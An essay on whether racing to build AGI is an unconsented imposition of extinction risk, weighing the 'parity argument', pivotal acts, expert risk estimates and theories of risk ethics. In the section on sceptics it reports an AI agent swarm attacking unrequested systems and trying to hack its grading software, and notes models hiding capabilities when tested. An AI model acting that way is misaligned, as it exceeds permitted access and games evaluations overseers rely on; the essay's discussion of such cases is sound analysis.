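# Building AGI as an Unconsented Imposition of Risk on Humanity

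## The argument and the order in which to test it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other companies are trying to build it, and the US government wants American firms to get there before Chinese ones. Many of the builders also think that AGI might kill everyone, or that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work) might. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that puts extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Such a danger is called an existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

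Almost nobody who faces the risk from AGI has agreed to it, which supports an obvious complaint against the AI companies. It also supports the parity argument, which concerns the people who want to stop those companies. On this argument, racing to AGI and forcibly stopping the race are both things that a few people do to everyone else without asking, so being unilateral cannot count against only one of them.

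The complaint is easiest to see in a small case. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), imagines a family of three in a taxi that reaches a drawbridge just as it starts to lift. The driver asks them whether he should try to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. The family says no, and the driver waits.

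Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release a new model, GPT-5. Häggström sees three differences between the two cases, and thinks each makes Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's. The passengers know the odds, while nobody has a reliable figure for an AI model. The stakes in the AI case are vastly larger, for good and ill. And the driver asked his passengers, whereas Altman has asked very few of his eight billion fellow humans, perhaps none. Häggström is probably right about the odds and the asking. The effect of the stakes is harder to judge, because the passengers would gain only five minutes, while AI might produce life-saving medicine. A passenger bleeding to death on the way to hospital might well tell the driver to jump, but the decision would still belong to the people in the car.

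Risk imposition means acting so that other people face a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A driver who jumps the bridge without asking has imposed a risk even if the car lands safely. Consent means agreeing freely, with knowledge of the risk and the power to refuse it. The taxi passengers meet these conditions because they know the risk, nobody is pressing them, and the car stays where it is if they say no.

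In another version of the story, the driver accelerates without asking, and one of the passengers grabs the wheel. She may save everyone or put the car in the canal, and she hasn't asked the other two either.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the parity argument runs:

1. Racing to build AGI imposes a grave risk, up to and including extinction, on everyone alive.
2. Nearly all of these people have not consented to it.
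3. Forcibly stopping the race would also impose costs and risks on people who have not consented.
4. So no option, including the option of letting the race go on, is free of unconsented imposition.

The first premise has support from inside the companies. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both firms of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who runs another of its safety teams, wrote that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. These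 are personal judgments that can't be checked against past cases, but they make it hard for the companies to claim they didn't know about the risk.

Premise 2 looks even safer. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Many of them presumably learned only then what some developers believe, and hearing about a risk does not give people the power to refuse it.

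Critics of the AI companies tend to pass over Premise 3, while the companies' most enthusiastic supporters have pressed it hardest. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI would have prevented had it been built "a form of murder"; *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes him as an example of an ethics that turns building into a duty. A reader can accept the premise without calling these deaths murder. If AI would bring new medicines sooner, then a halt means that some people die who would have lived, and nobody has asked for their consent. The premise also covers other risks of countervailing action, meaning any action to stop or slow AGI development. Such action ranges from ordinary legislation to a single actor's forced halt, and at the forceful end it could start a war.

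Line 4 follows from these premises only if racing and forcible stopping are the only options, but states could also agree on a halt by treaty, or legislatures could pass one. Treaties and statutes bind people who voted against them or had no vote, so they too are, strictly speaking, unconsented impositions, and line 4 still holds. But this reply works only if "unilateral" means that the people affected have not agreed, which makes every option unilateral. If the word instead means that one actor decides alone, a law that parliament passes after a public debate is less unilateral than sabotage by one laboratory, and a defender of the parity argument has to explain why that difference shouldn't matter.

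### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Line 4 could be taken to support two conclusions that are easy to confuse. The weak conclusion is that the fact that an action is unilateral is not a decisive objection to it, because every alternative is unilateral too. The strong conclusion is that the race lowers the moral bar for decisive action to stop it.

A reader can consistently accept the weak conclusion and reject the strong one. The weak conclusion removes only one objection to a halt. If a halt would start a war, leave one laboratory in command of all the others, or simply fail, those remain equally strong reasons against it. The strong conclusion needs a further premise, that the racers' conduct changes what others may do to stop them. Something like this holds in ordinary self-defence, where an attacker loses the right not to be hit. It's much less clear how it could hold for bystanders.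 Most of the people who would die in a war over data centres had no part in building AGI, and a company's recklessness does not obviously make it more acceptable to kill them.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument draws on a 2022 dispute among writers on AI safety. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argued that the world cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems, are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He estimated that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Holding back would only delay this, he argued, and if the leaders built a weak, safe system, someone else would build a strong one. He concluded that whoever has AGI first must use it for a pivotal act, a decisive action by one actor that ends the danger from others building unsafe AGI. His usual example was "burn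 all GPUs", which he said he did not advocate and had chosen as a mild overestimate of the power such an act would take.

*"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (Critch, 2022) sets out a version of this reasoning that Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had heard from dozens of people, and rejects its last step. The argument has three steps: (1) AGI could cause human extinction; (2) if the first group to build AGI makes a safe one but allows other projects to keep running, one of those will probably build an unsafe one; (3) therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy everybody else's hardware. Critch accepts the first two steps, asking only that "the group allows" become "the world allows", but denies that the third follows, because outsiders and governments can share the work. His definition of "forcibly" is wider than violence and includes any method that violates, or threatens to violate,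 private property or the norms of public communication. Wiping a competitor's data would count, and so would an AI-generated media campaign to get a rival shut down by legal means, even if nobody came to any harm. Critch's sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), proposes that many institutions together bring about the outcome others wanted from a single act.

That dispute was mostly about what one laboratory may do to others. The next year, the debate turned to the general public as well. In the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) called for a multinational ban on large training runs, backed by a willingness to destroy a rogue data centre. During the uproar that followed, the LessWrong post *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argued that the average person might reasonably see building AGI as a hostile act, whether or not the AGI turned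 out well.

The post argues that you may risk your own life on a scheme to get rich, but I can object if you risk mine as well. Someone who risks the whole world is risking the lives of people who have never heard of AI. The obvious reply is that success would benefit everyone. The post answers with the case of a short-sighted man whom a stranger seizes in an alley, drugs and treats with laser eye surgery. Even if the man wakes up with perfect sight, the stranger has harmed him by taking away his power to choose.

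The second step concerns AGI that does exactly what its makers want. It would spread their values more forcefully than any earlier invention has, and most people hold different values. The writer imagines a developer with a finger on the button while all eight billion people file past, each with a gun and a guarantee of impunity, and guesses that the developer would be dead before the hundredth person. From this the writer predicts, in the third step, that people, institutions and perhaps nuclear-armed states may go to extremes to stop even a well-behaved AGI. Critics answered that the same complaint would condemn industrialisation. The writer does not treat consent as absolute and accepts that low enough odds of extinction and large enough benefits might in principle outweigh the harm, but doubts that they do.

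In the comments on *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, the writer extended the complaint to the would-be rescuers, which links the post to the parity argument. Nobody wants a safe AGI to conquer them either, the comment argued; many would rather die, and they will try to strike first. The writer therefore held the racers and the world-savers guilty of the same offence and favoured a multinational ban, but allowed that conquest might be defensible if extinction really were the only alternative. The strong conclusion depends on whether that exception applies, since its supporters think the world is already in that position or close to it.

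### An example with invented numbers

It helps to have one case with fixed figures to test all this on. Every number in it is invented.

Developer A is about to build a system with a 2% chance of killing all 8 billion people. If A drops out, its rival B will build the same system a year later, with the same 2% chance. The 2% is the risk from the race as a whole, so if A's system is safe, B's adds no further risk. The system would also yield medicines that prevent 2 million deaths a year. Actor C can stop both developers for ten years, during which safety researchers would halve the AI risk to 1%. But the halt carries a 1% chance of a war that kills 100 million people, and it delays the medicines by ten years.

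Multiplying each chance by the number of people who would die gives the expected deaths:

| | The race goes on | A alone drops out | C halts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI kills everyone | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Expected deaths from AI | 160 million | 160 million | 80 million |
| Expected deaths from war | 0 | 0 | 1 million |
| Deaths from later medicines | 0 | 2 million | 20 million |
| Total | 160 million | 162 million | 101 million |

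The middle column shows the basis for A's excuse. If A drops out alone, it protects nobody from AI and delays the medicines by a year. C's halt, however, would lead to 59 million fewer expected deaths than the race. The halt would itself lead to 21 million expected deaths, so it has to cut the AI risk by more than about a quarter of a percentage point to save lives overall. With Hubinger's figure of more than 10% in place of the 2%, the race would lead to more than 800 million expected deaths.

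However, the bottom row alone is not enough to reach a verdict. If the race goes on, there is a 98% chance that the AI kills nobody, whereas if C steps in, deaths from delayed medicine are nearly certain. The people who would die from the delay are also mostly different from those AI would otherwise have killed, so adding the two groups together already takes a side on a moral question.

### The tests

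The order of the tests matters because failing an early one can make the later ones unnecessary. For instance, if the risk were negligible, nobody would need to ask whether the public had agreed to it.

1. The size of the risk and who imposes it. Premise 1 fails if the danger is tiny, or if it belongs to nobody in particular.
2. Whether exposure to a risk wrongs people. Every motorist exposes pedestrians to some danger, so there has to be a line between that and a wrong, and A's 2% has to fall on the far side of it.
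3. Reciprocity. Motorists and pedestrians can at least trade places. If the public imposes nothing comparable on A, one common excuse for risky conduct is gone.
4. Consent. Legality, the everyday use of AI products or the state of public opinion might amount to a kind of agreement, and then premise 2 would be false.
5. The cost of stopping. This settles how heavy the burden in premise 3 really is, and who carries it.
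6. Moral differences between the options. Two acts can both lack consent and still differ, say because one creates a danger and the other lets it run. A large enough difference breaks the parity.
7. Overreach. An argument that also condemns the steam engine probably has a faulty premise somewhere.
8. Legal remedies. The better the protection that courts and regulators can give, the weaker the case for C to act by force.
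9. Action. Whatever survives the other tests still has to be matched to particular measures, and a reason that is good enough for a statute may be nowhere near good enough for sabotage.

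## How large the risk is and who imposes it

According to the first premise of the parity argument, racing to AGI is seriously dangerous and the danger comes from identifiable people. A comet on course for Earth would be just as deadly, but nobody would have imposed it.

There is no established figure for how dangerous AGI is. Company heads have offered guesses, researchers have answered surveys, and outside evaluators have checked Anthropic's claims about its own models. Some of their apparent disagreement arises because they are estimating different things.

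### Figures from the builders

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given the most quoted estimate of the risk. In September 2025 an interviewer asked him for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity or does something comparably terrible. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said he hated the term, then put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his earlier estimate of a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Both phrases could include outcomes other than extinction, such as AI helping a dictator take permanent control of the world, in which case most people might still be alive.

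Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, gives the same range for Amodei and 10–20% for Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models. Altman told Shontell that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would defy his investors if he had to stop AI development. In July he had declined to give a number, though he thought AI probably wouldn't kill everyone, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). Yet Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes him as saying of the newest models that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". These positions are hard to reconcile, because exposing eight billion people to unknown risks is gambling with them, whatever odds he would give.

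Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He wrote that most people could die in that case, but did not give a probability.

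*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports critics' charge that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour the biggest firms. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public when its researchers spoke out. But Coxon resigned to give his warning, and he wrote that executives tone down their language for the press and sound more frightened in private. Marks added that senior employees generally worry more than junior ones. Self-selection may be a bigger source of bias than greed. People who think AI could transform or destroy the world are more likely to work on it, so the companies' staff are not a random sample of informed opinion.

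### Surveys, a panel and an outside review

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One of their questions, reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Asked separately how things would go once AI could outperform people at every task, 38% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction.

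The answers depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. Before an event at Harvard about extinction, the organisers asked their audience a close variant of the 2023 question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend such an event presumably fear extinction more than most.

A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers more kinds of harm but sets a much lower bar. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. They estimated that if companies and governments carry on as they are, 18 of the 24 each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. They rated AI systems with dangerous capabilities highest, at 21.5%. Even with practical safeguards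 in place, they put no risk below 5%.

However, a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or comparable harm to society. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, so the 21.5% figure is not the chance of extinction. The categories also overlap (an AI-designed bioweapon fits at least two of them), so the 24 figures can't simply be added. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

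The companies' own claims about their current models are much more reassuring. Anthropic said in August 2026 that its models' misalignment, or tendency to pursue goals nobody intended, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do much damage, and less because of safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the published review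 has no redactions.

A second assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on far more internal data. METR also found the risk from the July models low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

These reviews don't contradict Amodei's 25%, because they cover existing models, while his estimate was about where AI development leads. If today's systems are safe mostly because they are weak, their safety is little reason to expect stronger ones to be safe.

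### The case for doubting it

The sceptics' most common complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now, such as spreading misinformation and making biased decisions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) sets this out as a formal argument, in which talk of extinction distracts because it feeds hype and investment, gives technology executives too much say over policy, and draws politicians towards future problems. The paper replies that nobody has shown that the talk caused the investment, that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and that more money could pay for work on both kinds of harm. Even if the complaint is correct and people should pay more attention to present harms, AGI could still kill everyone. The complaint therefore doesn't count against premise 1, which is about what the racers are doing.

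Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values as basic as not killing everybody. The usual reply is that a system can understand a value without having it. Many philosophers and AI researchers hold that almost any goal can go with almost any degree of intelligence, and that staying switched on and acquiring resources would help with nearly all goals. This shows only that a highly intelligent system that would kill people is possible. How likely one is depends on what training produces, and recent evidence on that counts against Mitchell's optimism. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software that was grading them, even though today's models can explain why breaking into a stranger's server is wrong.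 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could have done catastrophic damage.

I think a better argument for the sceptic is that AI won't go from harmless to unstoppable overnight, so people will have many checkpoints at which to notice trouble and step in. The swarm is evidence for this, because it did little damage and helped persuade Amodei that the industry should slow down. But the argument assumes that people will see the warnings and act on them. METR doubts that Anthropic's methods would reliably show a rise in risk, and Häggström points out that testing fails if a model can tell it is being tested and hides what it can do. Somebody would also need the power to stop the race at a checkpoint.

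### Two mistakes about the numbers

A figure such as 10% for the risk that AGI destroys civilisation is a judgment, because nobody has watched many civilisations build AGI and counted how many died. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, puts the risk at 10–20% but also says that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". Saeri and colleagues likewise warn that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

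Häggström recalls a useful precedent from 1945, when some physicists worried that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. Before the test, three of them concluded that this was very unlikely, but their report ended by asking for further work because the argument was complex and lacked experimental support. The atmosphere did not ignite, and physicists now know that it couldn't have. The risk was therefore zero in one sense, but not in the sense that matters to a person deciding whether to press the button, because nobody there could be sure. Whether the people living nearby had a complaint when nothing happened is a separate question.

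It is also a mistake to ignore the number because it's a guess. Yann LeCun, another founder of the field, considers AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". A reader who is 90% sure that people like LeCun are right and the danger is zero, and who gives the remaining 10% to Hubinger's view that the chance of extinction is 10%, would still put the risk at 1%, or 80 million expected deaths. In the invented example, where C's halt causes 21 million expected deaths and halves the risk from AI, halting saves lives on balance if the race carries a risk of more than about 0.5%. Dismissing the danger therefore requires near certainty that the alarming estimates are wrong, not just doubt about them.

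The other mistake is to take a limit meant for the whole of AI development and apply it to each new model. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that everyone has a "Faust parameter": the highest probability of extinction at which he or she would still let AI development continue. He put his own at 2%. He defends it on the ground that humanity faces many other threats to its survival and that AI might save us from some of them. Häggström won't name his own figure, but says it is far below the current risk, which he judges to be well into double digits. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defended much higher limits than Aaronson's.)

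Häggström warns about how a developer might use such a number. If Altman decided that a 2% chance of destroying the world was acceptable for GPT-5, he would presumably accept it for GPT-6 and GPT-7 too, and his competitors could reason likewise about their own models. If each release independently carried a 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2%, each one could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

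The total risk depends heavily on whether the risks from each release are independent. If all the models share a design, their risks may be correlated. In the extreme case, where the models are either all safe or all deadly, the total risk after 35 releases is still 2%. Real models fall somewhere between that case and full independence. Surviving one release is some evidence that a similar model will be safe, but it is weaker evidence about a much more capable one, and developers are racing to make the next model more capable.

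### "Someone else will build it"

Even if the risk is large, it might not be imposed by anyone in particular. The panel in the Delphi study assigned the main responsibility for dealing with AI's dangers to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI, and considered users and the public the most exposed. How directly a developer causes the harm depends on how things go wrong. If a terrorist uses AI to design a plague, the terrorist is the murderer and the developer supplied a tool. A developer whose own system escapes control causes the resulting deaths more directly, because no other person's choice intervenes.

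The companies rarely deny that they are building AGI, but they say that refusing would change nothing. Amodei gives a version of this defence when he writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. The running example favoured this defence because it assumed that whatever would make A's system deadly would make B's deadly too, so the total risk is 2% with or without A.

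Suppose instead that the risks are independent, because the two firms use different methods and could make different mistakes. If both build, the chance that at least one system kills everyone is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%. If A drops out, it is 2%. A's decision to build therefore adds 1.96 percentage points, or about 157 million expected deaths, and A can no longer excuse it by saying the risk would be the same if it dropped out.

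Most real cases would fall somewhere between. If A drops out, the medicines arrive a year late and 2 million people die. But if A's system would be deadly, there is some chance that B's would be safe, and once that chance exceeds 1.25%, A's dropping out saves more lives on average than are lost to the delay. So the arithmetic supports "someone else will" only if A is almost sure that its rival would make the same fatal mistake.

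A might answer that it is the more careful builder. But building its system lowers the total risk only if that system keeps B's off the market or makes it harmless. Otherwise, A adds its own smaller risk to B's.

There is also a moral objection that applies even when the arithmetic favours A. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover describes a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit could steal one villager's lunch, but instead each takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit leaves believing he has harmed no one, although the villagers have no lunch left. An engineer or investor whose own contribution to the race is tiny is tempted to reason the same way. But with about eight billion people alive, a person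 who raises the chance of extinction by one in a billion is responsible for eight expected deaths.

Each of Glover's bandits takes a little, whereas A would create the whole risk, and B would create it if A stopped. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has a closer case, in which two people shoot the same man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, but Parfit denies that this excuses them, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together cause harm. On his account, the group responsible is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Neither A nor B can remove the 2% risk by stopping alone, but they could remove it by both stopping, so they impose it together. Otherwise each company could excuse itself by pointing to the other, and neither would be responsible for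 a risk that both worked to create.

Under Parfit's principle, A is party to a wrong, but the principle is less helpful about what A should do if B won't stop. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith faced a version of this question in November 2025, when he took a job at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he writes that the technology such firms are building has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's whole future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He thinks the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the risk, and that the only viable justification is that somebody else might build superintelligence anyway.

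He went anyway, because he thinks the good Anthropic is unusually well placed to do, such as safety research on the most advanced models, probably outweighs its contribution to the race. He also considers whether Anthropic should do what it wishes every developer would do, and stop. He rejects this because some developers say they will keep going whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic stopping would not make them stop. He accepts that a time may come when it should drop out regardless. One reader commented that the post looked like a complete case against taking the job. That seems to me unfair to his reasoning, though the reasoning does depend heavily on the single premise that the others won't stop.

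Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is against the racers' own interests. They argue that it raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and leaves safety research too little chance to work. They also doubt that the winner would completely dominate the losers. They add that fear of a rival's domination is just as good a reason to seek an agreement that prevents anyone from dominating, perhaps backed by careful deterrence. Their argument gives every racer a reason to stop, but a racer that misjudges its own interests will carry on, and an agreement needs some way to detect cheating.

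The excuse that rivals would go ahead anyway was easier to make before the autumn of 2026. Amodei has since proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of development and that their governments then seek terms with authoritarian ones, and Altman has alluded to a pact with his competitors to slow down. When rival firms each say they would stop if the others did, none of them can keep treating the others' development as inevitable. They can still cite a developer that refuses any such pact, which for the American companies usually means a Chinese one.

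## When exposing someone to a risk wrongs them

Together, A and B give everyone alive a 2% chance of dying. But motorists endanger strangers too. Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling permissible risks from wrongful ones, and whether A passes depends on the test.

The tests are easier to compare if A has an alternative that involves no force. Suppose A and B could agree to wait ten years while safety researchers halve the risk. If they race instead, the chance that AI kills everyone is 2% rather than 1%, so each person's risk rises by one percentage point. But the medicines arrive ten years sooner and save 20 million lives, which lowers the average person's risk of death by a quarter of a point.

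### Counting expected deaths

The simplest test is to pick the option with the fewest expected deaths. Racing leads to 160 million expected deaths and waiting to 100 million, so by this test A should wait. But if the medicines would prevent more than 8 million deaths a year, rather than the assumed 2 million, A should race. Around 60 million people die every year, so someone who expects AI to cure most cancers and heart disease could defend a figure above 8 million.

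The method gives results that are hard to accept when the probabilities are tiny and the losses enormous. Häggström considers what would follow if GPT-5 had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The expected death toll would be 8,000, which seems far too many for one product. If future generations count as well, the expected loss is much larger. Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, so the same risk would mean an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than are alive today. Bostrom's larger estimates, which allow for settling other galaxies, are so high that even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of trillions. Häggström thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe (a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War), so the method implies that nobody should ever cross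 one.

He therefore gives the calculation serious weight but does not let it settle the matter alone. But his doubts don't help A, because 2% is not a tiny probability. It is about the chance of drawing the ace of spades from a shuffled pack, and people insure their houses against much less likely losses.

A more practical worry is that estimates of the risk from AGI, unlike the invented 2%, are guesses. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that for non-experts the main part of the risk may be the possibility that the experts are wrong. If A announced that its system had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, people could reasonably worry more about whether A had calculated the odds correctly than about the one-in-a-million chance.

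Even with perfect figures, the expected-value test doesn't account for who takes the risk and who gets the benefit. According to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, maximising expected value makes no moral distinction between taking a risk yourself for some gain and exposing someone else to the same risk for the same gain. A climber who accepts a 2% chance of falling to her death for the view does nothing wrong. A man who secretly gives a stranger a 2% chance of death so that he can enjoy the view acts wrongly, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

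### A right not to be put at risk

Rights theories start from that difference. Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger, the chamber is empty, and the stranger never finds out. Philosophers call this a "pure" risk imposition, following Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay "Imposing Risks" (1985), because no injury results. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, argues that the man has still violated the stranger's rights. No amount of enjoyment could justify the act, a bystander could have used force to stop him, and a court could punish him. A's 2% risk equals that of firing a revolver with fifty chambers and one bullet. If building the system is the same kind of act, the case for stopping A by force becomes much stronger.

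It is hard to say where a right against being exposed to risk stops. A woman who makes toast slightly raises the chance of a fire that kills her neighbour, but she doesn't violate his rights. If every risk violated a right, people could do almost nothing, which is known as the problem of paralysis. Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how improbable a harm must be before a person may risk it without violating anyone's rights, and he found no principled answer. He considered a sliding scale, on which the permitted probability falls as the harm gets worse. But he worked in a tradition which holds that stealing even a pin violates a right, and if a small but certain loss counts, it is hard to explain why a small chance of a large loss doesn't.

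According to a Stockholm University summary of the debate, Thomson argued that a threshold is needed to avoid paralysis. Smith considers a threshold of one in 500,000. A's 2% risk is 10,000 times higher, so A violates everyone's rights under this threshold and any other that people are likely to propose. But a more careful developer might lower the risk, and then two known problems with the threshold would start to matter.

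Two cases challenge the view that imposing a risk violates someone's rights only if the risk exceeds a threshold. In the first, a man plays Russian roulette on a victim with a gun picked at random from 100,000 six-shooters, only one of which has a bullet in it. The victim's risk is one in 600,000. Even if that is below the threshold, a bystander could still stop the player and a court could still punish him. In the second, from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical into a pond, which gives his one neighbour a one-in-a-thousand chance of poisoning, or into a river, which gives each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between those two figures, using the river violates nobody's rights, although there is a 63% chance that it poisons somebody.

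Unlike the risks from the river, the risks AI poses to different people are not independent, because either everyone dies or no one does. If a developer cut each person's risk to one in a million, the chance that anyone died would also be one in a million. This could help a defender of thresholds a little, but the expected number of deaths would still be 8,000 from the AI, compared with one from the river.

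Smith's own solution is to ask whether the harm would need a special explanation. If making toast kills the neighbour, people will want to know how it happened, and the answer will involve bad wiring or a gas leak. If Russian roulette kills someone, nobody will need to ask, however many revolvers the player had to choose from, because one of them had to hold the bullet. Smith proposes that people have a right against acts of which their injury would be a normal outcome, meaning one that needs no special explanation. He thinks probability matters too, so roulette with more revolvers is less bad, but no number of revolvers makes it as innocent as making toast.

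For A, the result of this test depends less on the 2% than on how well A understands its own system. If engineers can't reliably give an AI the goals they intend, then deadly goals are a normal result of their methods, and a catastrophe would need no more explanation than the bullet. If A understood its method well, and disaster required both sabotage and the failure of several separate safeguards, A would be closer to the woman making toast. On present evidence, A's situation looks more like roulette. Christiano expects people to lose control of superintelligence unless alignment improves, and METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited abilities.

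A will say that it doesn't want to kill anyone and is only after the medicines and the money. McCarthy thought that intentions of this kind explain why making toast is acceptable and playing Russian roulette on someone isn't. Smith responds with the case of a man whose toaster is broken and whose acquaintance offers him a slice of toast if he plays low-risk roulette on a neighbour. The man only wants the toast and bears the neighbour no ill will, but that hardly makes what he does any better.

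### Paying for the risk

McCarthy avoids paralysis in another way. He accepts that every risk, even that of using a toaster, infringes a right, but holds that a strong enough reason can justify the infringement. For example, someone who suddenly falls ill may take a life-saving drug from another person's store if there is no time to ask. The usual objection is that this makes rights too weak, since wanting toast would have to be reason enough to override one. A has a far stronger reason, saving 20 million lives, and on McCarthy's view could argue that this justifies infringing everyone's rights.

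Even then it would probably owe them something, as the sick person presumably owes the owner for the drug. Nozick lists three ways to treat a risky act. Society can forbid it, allow it if the actor compensates the people he actually harms, or allow it if he compensates everyone he endangers. Compensating only those harmed is much the easiest to run, and liability insurance works roughly like this. Nobody can pay the dead, so Nozick suggests that a person could sell, while alive, the right to the money that would go to his estate. Under this arrangement, A would owe compensation only if its system killed everyone, and then there would be no estate, nobody to honour the sale, and no A to pay.

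The remaining option is to pay all 8 billion people in advance. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, uses an invented figure of $500,000 as compensation for losing an arm. If a life were worth only that much, compensation for a 2% risk of death would be $10,000 a person, or $80 trillion in total, which is more than half of what the world produces in a year. No company could pay that, and most people would want more for their lives than for an arm, while some wouldn't accept any amount.

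Nozick also asks whether neighbours who stop a factory owner from using an efficient but very risky process must make up his lost profit. "Surely not", he answers. By the same reasoning, nobody would owe A for the profits it lost by stopping. But his answer doesn't cover the patients who would have taken A's medicines, because they didn't create the danger.

### Justifying the risk to each person

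Under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Endörfer explains two rules for deciding when a rejection is reasonable. People may object only on their own behalf, so many small complaints don't add up to a large one. And it is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. So it is wrong to kill Bob to spare ten million people slight discomfort, because none of them has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

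Contractualists disagree about when to weigh people's complaints. Ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends a view of this kind. Ex post contractualists look at what happens to people afterwards, and give full weight to a harm that is almost certain to happen to someone, even if nobody can yet tell whom.

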